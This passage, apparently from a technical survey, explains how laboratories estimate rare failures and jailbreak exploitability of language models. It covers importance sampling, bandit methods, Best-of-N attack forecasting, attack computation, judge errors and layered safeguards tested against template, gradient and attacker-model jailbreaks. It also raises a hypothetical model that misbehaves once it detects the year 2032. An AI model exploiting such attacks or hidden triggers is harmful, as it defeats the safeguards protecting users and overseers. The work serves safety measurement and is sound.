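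Suppose that requests with a forged receipt make up 1 in 10,000 of a shop's ordinary requests, and that the shop's assistant wrongly grants a tenth of them. The failure rate is 0.00001. The laboratory draws half its tests from the forged-receipt requests and half from a few common kinds of request that the assistant handles well. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 tests the laboratory can expect about 50 failures, which gives the correct failure rate of 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.00001. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.000007 to 0.000013. With plain sampling, the laboratory would need about five million tests to see 50 failures.

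Uesato and colleagues worked out which sampler gives the least noisy estimate. If the agent only sometimes falls from the same starting pose, the sampler should draw each pose in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its failure probability. Suppose two poses are equally common, but one always leads to a fall and the other does so 1 time in 100. The sampler should draw the second a tenth as often as the first.

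Nobody knows these failure probabilities in advance, so the researchers reused the neural network predictor that had guided their search for falls. They drew an ordinary pose, kept it with a probability that rose with the predicted danger, and otherwise drew again. They ran the compute-heavy simulation only on the poses they kept. The predictor's errors affect the noise in the estimate but not its average, as long as the prediction is never zero for a pose that can lead to a fall. If the predictor overstates the danger of every pose by the same factor, the estimate doesn't change.

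Plain sampling needed about 510,000 attempts for the humanoid to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time, while importance sampling needed 15,000. For a simulated racing car the figures were 11,000 and 750. The researchers also suggest running both methods side by side and relying on the plain estimate if plain sampling finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of attempts.

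The weights are harder to compute for requests in free text, because nobody knows how probable a particular paragraph is in ordinary use. Angell and colleagues avoid this by keeping the request fixed and estimating how often the model gives a harmful answer to it. They draw answers from a version of the model whose internal activations are shifted to make harmful answers more common. Both versions assign an exact probability to any answer, so the weight is the ratio of those probabilities. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and in general they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force.

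### Failures where the sampler never looks

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the sampler never draws some of the queries that cause failures. Suppose the shop's assistant also pays out on a kind of request the laboratory has never thought of, and these failures occur with probability 0.0001 in ordinary use. The true failure rate is now 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00011. But the sampler never draws the new kind of request, so the estimate is still 0.00001, one eleventh of the true rate.

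The confidence interval still runs from about 0.000007 to 0.000013 and does not reflect the error, because it measures only how much the estimate would vary if the laboratory repeated the test with the same sampler. Running a hundred times as many tests would narrow the interval to within 3 per cent of the same wrong figure.

Giving the missing requests a tiny chance of being drawn hardly helps. Suppose they make up 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, the assistant fails on all of them, and the sampler draws one in every million tests. In a run of 1,000 tests, the laboratory has a 99.9 per cent chance of drawing none and getting about 0.00001 again. In the remaining runs it draws one, which has a weight of 0.0001/0.000001 = 100, and the estimate jumps to about 0.1. The average over many runs is the true rate, 0.00011, so the method is unbiased, but a single run will almost certainly give an estimate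 eleven times too low.

Drawing some tests from ordinary use caps the importance weights. If half the tests come from D, no weight can exceed 2. But 500 ordinary requests have only a 5 per cent chance of including one of the missed failures, and by the 3/n rule, finding no failures among them rules out only failure rates above 0.6 per cent. Ruling out a missed failure rate of 0.0001 would take about 30,000 ordinary tests. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed only for failures that the sampler can reach.

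Angell and colleagues also mix in the original model, but at every word instead of for whole answers. This keeps Q(x) above zero, as required, but the weights can still be enormous. With an even mix, each word can at most double the weight, so the limit for a 100-word answer is 2¹⁰⁰. Their better evidence is that, for most of the 313 harmful requests they tested, an estimate from 1,000 importance samples agreed with one from 10,000 plain samples.

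Uesato and colleagues also checked their estimates for the humanoid against 20 million attempts sampled without the predictor. They argue that their sampler must have covered all the important kinds of failure, since otherwise the estimates would have varied wildly. They acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of some poses, a limited number of samples will often give too low a failure rate. The 20 million attempts produced about 180 falls, which was enough to check the estimates, but they would probably have produced none if falls were a thousand times rarer.

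### Taylor's idea: a guess with a known limit

A laboratory could avoid the problem if it knew how bad its sampler's blind spots could be. Ryan Carey's *Online Learning 2* (2016) works through an idea from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor that assumes this knowledge. It uses a *bandit problem*, in which a learner chooses among several options, called arms, and finds out how good each is by trying it. Here each arm is a policy the AI system could follow. The learner tries K policies in a test phase where catastrophes do no harm, perhaps because they are simulated, and then picks one policy for real use.

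On an input x, a policy earns a reward R(x) between 0 and b and has a probability C(x) of causing a catastrophe. Its payoff is

R(x) − C(x)/τ

where τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is 0.0001, a certain catastrophe costs 10,000, while the reward in the example below is never more than 1. The learner wants a policy whose average payoff in ordinary use is within ε of the best one, and it accepts a probability δ of getting this wrong. ε is the regret tolerance.

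A standard bandit algorithm draws inputs from ordinary use. The number of tests it needs depends on the range of possible payoffs, which runs from −1/τ to b. Apart from a constant factor, the bound is

N₁ = K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε²

Carey describes τ as possibly very small, and as it shrinks this number explodes.

Taylor's method uses two distributions for each policy. The *risk distribution*, q, describes which inputs are responsible for that policy's catastrophes. It is the ordinary distribution restricted to cases that end in catastrophe, so q(x) is proportional to D(x)C(x). The learner doesn't know q but has a guess, q̂, with

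q̂(x) ≥ q(x)/a for every input x

where a is a known number. If a is 10, the guess must give each input at least a tenth of its true share of the risk. Carey calls this a grain of truth. The guess can waste most of its probability on harmless inputs, but it cannot leave out a dangerous one.

The learner draws one input from ordinary use to measure the reward and another from q̂ to measure the risk. It reweights the risk as in importance sampling, but caps the penalty:

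penalty = min( a(ε + b), D(x)C(x) / (q̂(x)τ) )

Now the payoff can never fall below −a(ε + b), and the number of tests no longer depends on τ:

N₂ = K (b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ) / ε²

The cap on the penalty for a catastrophe is just high enough for the learner to reject a dangerous policy. If b = 1, a = 10, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.0001, the cap is 10 × 1.1 = 11. Suppose a policy always pays out on forged receipts, which in this shop make up 1 in 1,000 requests. Its true average penalty is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The guess must put at least a tenth of its probability on forged receipts. At exactly a tenth, each forged receipt has an uncapped penalty of (0.001/0.1) × 10,000 = 100, which the cap reduces to 11. The average penalty over all draws is a tenth of 11, or 1.1. Since the reward is at most 1, the policy scores −0.1 or less. Carey assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe. That policy scores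 at least 0, so the dangerous one falls outside the tolerance of 0.1 and the learner rejects it.

Carey proves in general that any policy whose capped score is within ε of the best must have an average penalty below ε + b, and that the cap never applies to such a policy, so its score is its true payoff.

With these numbers, the ratio of the two bounds is

N₁/N₂ = [ (1 + 10,000) / (1 + 11) ]² ≈ 700,000

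The post understates the speed-up because it omits the square. For ten policies and a δ of 0.05, ignoring the constant factor, the standard method needs about 300 billion tests and Taylor's needs about 430,000.

The method depends on the grain of truth. If the guess puts only a hundredth of its probability on forged receipts while the learner still assumes that a is 10, the average penalty drops to 0.11. The dangerous policy can then score 0.89 and beat a safe one that earns 0.8, although its true payoff is about −9. Carey concedes that it may be very hard to find a guess good enough for every policy and input. He also notes that the learner has to know the ordinary distribution, and that the method stops being safe if the AI system can escape the simulation in which it is tested.

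One commenter objected that the bound grows with the square of a. If a is 100 instead of 10, the example needs about 86 times as many tests. The commenter suggested that repeatedly drawing inputs from the guess and checking for catastrophes would need tests only in proportion to a, which might make this simplest algorithm better. If a dangerous input causes a catastrophe every time, each draw from the guess exposes an unsafe policy with a probability of at least 1/a. By the 3/n rule, about 3a draws without a catastrophe are then enough to clear a policy, or 30 when a is 10.

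A reply in the comments conceded that the square was almost certainly unnecessary and that a more careful proof could probably remove it. The reply defended the main result, that the cost depends on a instead of 1/τ. It also noted that repeated checking is meant to find a policy with no catastrophes, whereas Taylor's method can be used to weigh a very small risk against a reward.

The sequel, *Online Learning 3*, lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks at each step, after seeing how likely the learner is to pick each policy. The learner decides at random whether a step is a test, which reveals the result but earns nothing, or real use, which earns a payoff but reveals nothing. Over T steps, both the number of tests and the total shortfall grow in proportion to T^(5/6), again regardless of τ. Ignoring constants, a million steps would include about 100,000 tests. But the proof assumes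 that the learner has an overestimate of how often it should check each choice, and that this overestimate makes it test instead of act whenever the risk is too high, whatever the adversary does.

Later theory suggests that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. It proves that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall towards zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary problems without catastrophes.

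### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Importance sampling estimates how often the controller fails in ordinary use. This differs from its exploitability because an attacker chooses the requests, and the importance weights cancel the effect of such choices.

A request that comes up once in a million and always triggers a false refund adds only 0.000001 to the estimate, however often the laboratory tests it. Without the weights, the laboratory would get the mean adversarial loss from the previous section, which assumes the attacks come in fixed proportions. Real attackers move to another weakness when the laboratory repairs one, so no set of weights fixed in advance can give the exploitability.

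A low ordinary failure rate does put some limit on an attacker. Since D(x)r(x) is one term in the sum that makes up p, it cannot be larger than p, and therefore

r(x) ≤ p / D(x)

If p is one in a million, a request that makes up 1 in 100,000 of ordinary traffic can cause a failure at most a tenth of the time. For a request that turns up once in a billion, the limit is above 1, so the request could cause a failure every time, and attackers have good reason to use such unusual requests.

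To measure exploitability, the laboratory has to search for the requests that work, and Christiano argued in 2018 that such a search will probably always miss some. He supposed, for illustration, that finding the Nth failure took 2ᴺ seconds. A one-day search would then reach the sixteenth failure, and a one-year search the twenty-fourth. A thousand times as much computing power would add only ten more. The world outside the laboratory is far more complex than any training procedure, so failures would appear there that the laboratory could not find. Experiments would have to show how the search time really grows, but any steep growth favours attackers who together have more time than the laboratory.

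His answer was to make the adversary's task easier. The notes *Low vs High Stakes Alignment* list two of his suggestions: let the adversary alter the model's internal activations directly, and *amplify* the adversary, which means giving it enough help from AI systems to make it more capable than the model it attacks. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* presents another, which is to let the adversary describe a dangerous input instead of producing it. This helps because some dangerous inputs involve future situations that nobody can predict in detail, so they can't be written out in training. For example, if a model misbehaves once it detects that the year is 2032, the adversary could specify an input that shows the year to be 2032 without having to forge a convincing day's news from that year.

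If the easier task includes every real attack, a model that is safe against everything the adversary can do in that task is also safe against the real attacks. There can be false alarms, though, because some changes to the activations may not correspond to any possible request. A model trained to withstand those changes may lose useful behaviour without becoming any safer against real attacks.

Christiano also hoped that researchers could look inside a model to see under what conditions it would fail, then write training data for those conditions. He warned that many rounds of this might remove only the failures that people can understand. He thought that a team with any doubt about its methods should treat a single potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

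A commenter accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but doubted that anyone could know that it had. This is the problem of obscurity again. A mathematical proof would settle the matter, but it needs a precise statement of what counts as a failure. The commenter also expected a proof to require far more checks against that statement than training would. Christiano replied that this wasn't clear in general, since a safety property could be easy to satisfy even when the model's task is hard. He thought his approaches might work together, but called all of them very difficult.

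### Estimating failures that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center has tried to estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example. The standard illustration of why this could be possible is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of digits that looks random. Nobody can find an input that makes the widely used hash function SHA-256 produce a particular output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. But treating the output as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

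Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether something similar works for neural networks. They used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. A "failure" meant the model predicted one particular *token*, a word or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happened with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured using about 4.3 billion samples per model and kind of input. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have found no failures.

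Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produced the token. One changed the probability of each word in the input separately. The other altered inputs step by step and could detect combinations of words. This second method did better on the larger models.

A third method recorded the model's activations just before the final step instead of searching for such inputs. It split each record into two uncorrelated parts, assumed that the parts were fully independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counted how many of those would produce the token.

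Both importance-sampling methods, which search for failing inputs, beat the recombination method in this experiment, and recombination beat a simple bell-curve estimate. Wu and Hilton remained interested in recombination because of its possible use in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is adversarial training, because the model learns from the failing inputs that the search found. Training it to lower an estimate that doesn't rely on such inputs could reduce failures that no search has found.

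Such estimates could also help against attackers. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to include every input the model might meet, however improbable, and checking that the estimated probability of catastrophe is low enough. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if the inputs are random strings of 20 tokens, each has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. Ruling out even one catastrophic input would require an estimate accurate below that level. Their experiment stopped at 10⁻⁹ and covered only single-token outputs, whereas the failures people worry about involve long answers or chains of actions.

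Later work has found problems with the estimators and with the way Wu and Hilton scored them. Their score penalises an estimate that is ten times too low nearly five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high, and it is undefined for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

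Parulekar and Liu also found that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Their method uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be reached in six steps, each of which one sample in ten survives. At each step, the method discards the samples furthest from failure, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. Parulekar and Liu apply it to activations instead of text. When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat recombination on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could score better because its estimates were higher. Their method draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, and any mismatch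 between the two biases the result.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to the text that a model writes. They sample only from the original model, so they need no second model, and periodically shift the remaining samples towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models. The method relies on early signs that an answer will end in the rare event, so it would help little with failures that have none.

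*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan calls for an estimator that is robust to adversaries, partly because training a model to lower the estimate, like lowering a surrogate risk, may hide failures without preventing them. Wu and Hilton tested their methods on models that had not been trained to lower the estimates, so their estimation errors could be much larger after such training.

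## Measurement studies: how accurately exploitability can be estimated in language models

Laboratories estimate exploitability by attacking a model, having a judge score the responses, and reporting the share of attacks that succeeded. This *attack success rate* depends on how many tries the attacker gets, how much computation the attack uses, how often the judge is wrong, and how the laboratory combines the results. Several studies from 2026 measured the resulting errors in language models, and laboratories can correct some of them.

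### Forecasting success over many tries

Many tests give the attacker one try per request, and some score only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) added repeated sampling to existing attacks and raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation.

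A laboratory can measure success over 1,000 tries by making 1,000 tries at every request, but few have the resources to do this for every attack and every new version of a model. Some requests are much harder to get past a model than others, so laboratories can't rely on the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for the chance of at least one success in N tries, which assumes that every try succeeds with the same probability p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a forecasting method that accounts for these differences between requests.

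Let θ be the probability that one try at a particular request succeeds. SABER assumes that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The average of θ is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have a θ close to zero.

All N tries at a request fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying the density by this term only raises the exponent of (1 − θ) by N, so the average over all requests has an exact formula:

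Success within N tries = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the total area under the curve θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) between 0 and 1. The ratio of the two areas, which is the probability that every try fails, equals a product with one factor per try:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the first factor is 4.5/5, or 0.9, so a single try succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The hundredth factor is 103.5/104, so a request that has failed 99 times has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding on the next try, because the easy requests have already succeeded. Multiplying the factors gives a success rate of 45 per cent within 10 tries and about 80 per cent within 100. If every request had the same 10 per cent chance on each try, the figures would be 65 per cent and over 99.99 per cent.

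For large N, the share of requests that have never given way shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). In the example, a hundred times as many tries cut that share to about a tenth. Feng and colleagues use this to extend a measured success rate S(n), after n tries per request, to a larger number N:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

They estimate α by fitting a Beta distribution to how often each request succeeded in the n tries. From the 79.8 per cent at 100 tries, the formula predicts 93.6 per cent at 1,000, and the exact value is 93.5.

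Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 tries per request for each of the twelve combinations to establish the true success rates, then used 100 tries per request to forecast success within 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true θ. The simpler method assumes that if 100 tries at a request all fail, later tries will fail too. In the example with α = 0.5, the first 100 tries all fail for a fifth of requests, but for about two-thirds of those, a later try succeeds before the thousandth.

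SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it forecast a success rate of 82.5 per cent for an attack that reached 88.6. It underestimated success rates more often than it overestimated them, and underestimates are more dangerous in a safety test.

The study also found that the number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the letters of a request succeeded less often than a specially trained attacker model on one try, but more often within 15 tries. Within 1,000 tries, the random attack succeeded on 93 per cent of requests and the trained model on 75 per cent. A laboratory that chose between them by one-try success would have picked the attack that is weaker when an adversary can try many times.

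The forecasts depend on several assumptions. Tries must be independent, so the method doesn't cover an adaptive attacker who learns from each refusal. The Beta distribution must also fit the data, and by the researchers' own checks it did in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. The distribution also implies that every request will succeed after enough tries. If the controller always blocks some share of requests, success levels off below 100 per cent, and Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for that case. α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, model and judge, so a laboratory has to estimate them again when any of these changes.

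When the number of tries is limited, testing more requests is usually better than testing each one more often. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 tries at each of 1,000 requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues found that the highest success probability among a sample of different requests rises predictably with the size of the sample, and used this to forecast failures over up to a thousand times as many requests. Their forecast depends on the least resistant requests, whereas success over many tries at a fixed set of requests depends on the most resistant ones, with θ near zero. In the example, an attacker who wants one particular harmful answer gets it within 100 tries about 80 per cent of the time. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer is almost certain to get at least one by sending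 100 different requests once each.

Both methods forecast only what an attacker achieves by doing more of the same, so neither estimates exploitability itself.

### Counting the attacker's computation

The number of tries is a poor measure of effort when some tries take far more computation than others. An attack that puts a request into a ready-made template needs only one answer from the model, while one that uses the model's gradients may evaluate more than a hundred candidate prompts before generating an answer.

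Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put both on the same scale by counting arithmetic operations. They allow each attack up to ten queries per request and stop as soon as one succeeds. For each number of queries, they plot the attack's cumulative success rate against the average computation per request. The resulting *risk-compute curve* shows, for example, how much computation the attack needs to succeed on half the requests. Security engineers call a similar quantity the work factor of a lock or cipher.

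The researchers compared four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference training teaches it to favour better answers, and the last stage rewards it for correct answers that a program can check, such as those to mathematics problems. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten queries, followed by the computation it needed to succeed on half of them, in trillions of operations.

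| Version of Tulu 3 | Templates | Attacker model that rewrites requests | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100%; 9 | 100%; 11 | 100%; 59 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50%; 52 | 42%; never | 31%; never |
| After preference training | 67%; 41 | 75%; 80 | 52%; 521 |
| After training on checkable answers | 90%; 26 | 79%; 72 | 54%; 504 |

The model was most robust to all three attacks after supervised fine-tuning, and later training undid part of the gain. A developer who tested only after fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated the finished model's robustness.

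The choice of attack matters as much as the stage of training. A laboratory that ran only the gradient search on the finished model would conclude that an attack needs about 504 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, when templates need only 26 trillion.

Extra safety training made a second model, Qwen3-4B, more resistant to two attacks but less resistant to a third. It lowered the success rate of the attacker model from 98 to 75 per cent and that of templates from 86 to 83 per cent, but raised that of the gradient search from 36 to 67 per cent. The highest success rate of any attack therefore fell from 98 to 83 per cent. The least computation any attack needed to succeed on half the requests rose only from 21 to 25 trillion operations, so the training helped a little by both measures.

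An average over all requests can hide a weak spot. For the safety-trained Qwen model, breaking half the harassment requests took around five times as much computation as breaking half the cybercrime requests.

Computation is still an imperfect measure of effort. The gradient search needed 20 times as much computation against a 7-billion-parameter model as against a half-billion-parameter one, but much of that increase comes from running the larger model at every step. An attacker can also develop a prompt on a small model and use it on a larger one. Prompts that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the half-billion-parameter model worked on 15 per cent of requests to a different model with 8 billion parameters. Once an attacker has published a working prompt, reusing it takes almost no effort, so the curves are better estimates of the effort needed to find an attack than to repeat one. The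 experiments covered only small open models and did not include attacks adapted to a particular defence.

### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error, and neither goes away with more testing. Let p be the true failure rate, s the judge's *sensitivity*, which is the share of real failures it flags, and f its *false-positive rate*, which is the share of safe responses it flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate that a test will show on average:

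Observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent, the sensitivity 90 per cent and the false-positive rate 2 per cent. The observed rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288, or 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Here it returns (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1 per cent.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f, and at low failure rates f matters most. If the laboratory puts f at 2 per cent when it is really 2.5, the corrected rate comes out at 1.6 per cent. If f is really 1.5, it comes out at 0.4. To estimate a false-positive rate of 2 per cent to within half a percentage point, the laboratory would have to check about 3,000 safe responses by a more reliable method. Rechecking everything the judge flags may take less work. In this example, the judge flags 288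 responses in every 10,000, of which about 198 are false alarms. Rechecking them doesn't recover the real failures that the judge missed.

Judge errors also weaken the training signal. If training halves the true rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the observed rate falls only from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent.

A judge's false alarms matter more when each request is tried many times. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of its answers, independently of one another. With 100 tries per request, the model would appear to fail on 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent, of requests. Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of the process they forecast, so SABER forecasts what the judge will flag. For one attack on Llama, one judge put the success rate within 1,000 tries at 98 per cent and the other put it at 88 per cent, a difference six times SABER's average forecasting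 error.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) examined the language model they used as a judge unusually closely. When they sent it the same material twice, it changed its verdict in 4.7 per cent of cases, although they had set it to answer as consistently as possible. It refused to give a verdict on 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge classed 167 of those 240 as successful attacks, so counting refusals as safe would have hidden many failures. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge had flagged only 69 per cent of those labelled harmful. That figure depends on one person's labels, and because the sample consisted mostly of difficult cases, the judge's sensitivity on ordinary cases may well be higher.

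A judge's error rates can also differ from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80 per cent of each model's responses. It flags 76 per cent of the first model's failures and 16 per cent of its safe responses, but 90 per cent of the second model's failures and 30 per cent of its safe responses. The observed failure rates are therefore 46 and 60 per cent, although the models are equally safe. A laboratory has to estimate s and f separately for each model it compares. It also has to estimate them for each kind of attack, because some attacks produce garbled answers that judges tend to mistake for harmful ones.

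### Success rates that measure different things

Two success rates can both be accurate and still not be comparable. For a comparison to be valid, Chouldechova and colleagues require that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*) and that each rate be a good estimate of its quantity (*measurement validity*). To define the quantity, a laboratory has to specify its threat model and the mix of harmful goals it samples from.

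Huang and colleagues made a comparison that fails the first condition. They tested a method that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, and reported a success rate of 89 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a gradient-based attack on the same model. But they scored their own method on the best of 392 answers (8 at each of 49 settings) and the gradient-based attack on a single answer. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one 98 per cent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

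They then repeated the experiment on two sizes of the model and drew 49 answers at every setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed at about 20 per cent for most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings made the answers more random. More randomness gave many requests a small chance of success where they had almost none before, and 49 tries made at least one success likely. Most of the reported advantage thus came from the number of tries.

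The same effect can make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with around 50 tries per request, with a baseline that sent the plain request once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent each plain request 50 times to one of the safest models in that comparison, using a setting that makes answers very random, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded. The best jailbreak had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge.

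A measurement of exploitability can be invalid because some of the test requests don't break the rules they were meant to break. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' rules, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that of the ten political requests, one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. A model that answers such requests gets a high failure rate without having done anything wrong. If a laboratory also trains on these requests, the training would teach the model to refuse legitimate questions.

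### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Many controllers contain several safeguards, and a harmful answer gets out only if all of them fail. If each of two filters misses 10 per cent of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that the pair misses 1 per cent. This is correct only if the filters fail independently. When both see the same request, the exact rate at which both fail is

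p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures.

Two filters' errors can be correlated just because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose both filters miss a given request with the same probability θ, which varies across requests as in the earlier Beta example, so each filter misses 10 per cent on average. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the probability that both miss a request is the average of θ². This is 2.5 per cent, two and a half times the 1 per cent found by multiplying their average miss rates.

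Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on Vicuna-7B, an open model: a guard model (a separate language model that classifies requests and responses), two filters that examine a request's wording, two detectors that read Vicuna's internal activations, an instruction encouraging it to refuse, and a vote over altered copies of the request. They used a search program to attack the model with no safeguard and with each of the seven, in three runs over 100 harmful goals. The attacks succeeded 74 per cent of the time with no safeguard, 3 per cent with the guard model, and between 65 and 75 per cent with each of the other six.

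Multiplying those six rates predicts that about 14 per cent of attacks would get past all six safeguards combined. When the researchers tested the combination, 57 per cent succeeded. The prediction is too low because each rate already reflects the attacks that fail even against the model with no safeguards, and multiplying counts those failures six times.

A better estimate counts only the goals on which the search beat each of the six safeguards separately. That gave 47 per cent, which was still ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions, since one safeguard can change the next one's input. Chance in the search may also explain much of it. They found a correlation of 0.62 between the results of two separate runs against the bare model. Each run succeeds on 74 per cent of goals, so by the formula above both succeed on about 67 per cent. Requiring success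 in several separate runs therefore lowers the estimate even when there are no safeguards.

The stack's treatment of harmless requests, where no search was involved, gives clearer evidence of interaction. When the seven safeguards were tested individually, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The assembled controller refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

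Multiplication also fails because an attacker can adjust the request to each safeguard. A request that gets past one filter may be easy for another to catch, so separate attacks may find failures that no single request can cause together. The assembled controller could then be safer than the separate results suggest, and the only way to find out is to attack it as a whole. In this study, the researchers attacked four pairs of safeguards this way, and no pair was safer than its better member. All six safeguards together let through 57 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the best one alone.

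These results come from two open models with about 7 billion parameters, and the rates would differ for a commercial system. But the reasons for not multiplying the rates apply to any controller whose safeguards face the same attacker.

### Weak searches and lucky scores

When a laboratory tries many attacks and reports the highest success rate, the result is subject to two opposing biases. A weak search misses the best attack, so the result understates exploitability. But the highest score is also usually due in part to chance, so it overstates how well that particular attack works.

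Suppose a laboratory tests 20 attacks on 100 requests each, and every one of them has a true success rate of 10 per cent. By chance some will score 7 per cent and others 13. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 16 per cent on average. If the laboratory reports 16 per cent for the highest-scoring attack, it overstates that attack's true success rate by more than half.

Testing the winning attack again on new requests removes this bias, because luck in the first test has no effect on the second. The new score will be 10 per cent on average. The laboratory must report that score even if it is low, since repeating the test until the score looks high enough would bring the bias back. Generating new answers to the old requests does not remove the bias if the attack was chosen because it happened to suit those requests. Choosing the best of several results also biases statistical tests. Alotaibi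 and Ahmed ran their comparisons three times and pooled the results, because picking the most significant of the three would have roughly tripled the risk of a false finding.

Luck in the choice of attack is different from luck within an attack. If a real attacker needs only one harmful answer and gets it on the fiftieth try, a laboratory is right to count that as a success within 50 tries. The bias arises when the laboratory presents a lucky score as the attack's usual success rate.

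A fresh run does not correct for a weak search. Suppose an attack outside the 20 would succeed 40 per cent of the time. The laboratory's first figure of 16 per cent was then already below the system's exploitability, even though it overstated the chosen attack's success rate. The corrected figure of 10 per cent is accurate for that attack but further below the exploitability. The fresh run still gives a lower limit on exploitability. If the chosen attack succeeds on 100 of 1,000 fresh requests and the judge is reliable, the best attack within the same budget probably succeeds at least 8 per cent of the time.

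Such a limit can be far below the true figure, as it was for the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. In 300 attempts across three separate runs, the original search got past the guard model 3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 5.6 per cent). Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a different search, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites the request. This search tested about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts and got past the guard model 19 per cent of the time.

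## Experiments with stronger opponents: how much earlier tests missed

Changing the search multiplied the guard model's measured failure rate by six, and another search might raise it again. Nobody can calculate the best attack on a language model, so the gap between its measured failure rate and its true exploitability is unknown. For some games, a computer can calculate the best attack, so researchers can measure how far a search falls short of it.

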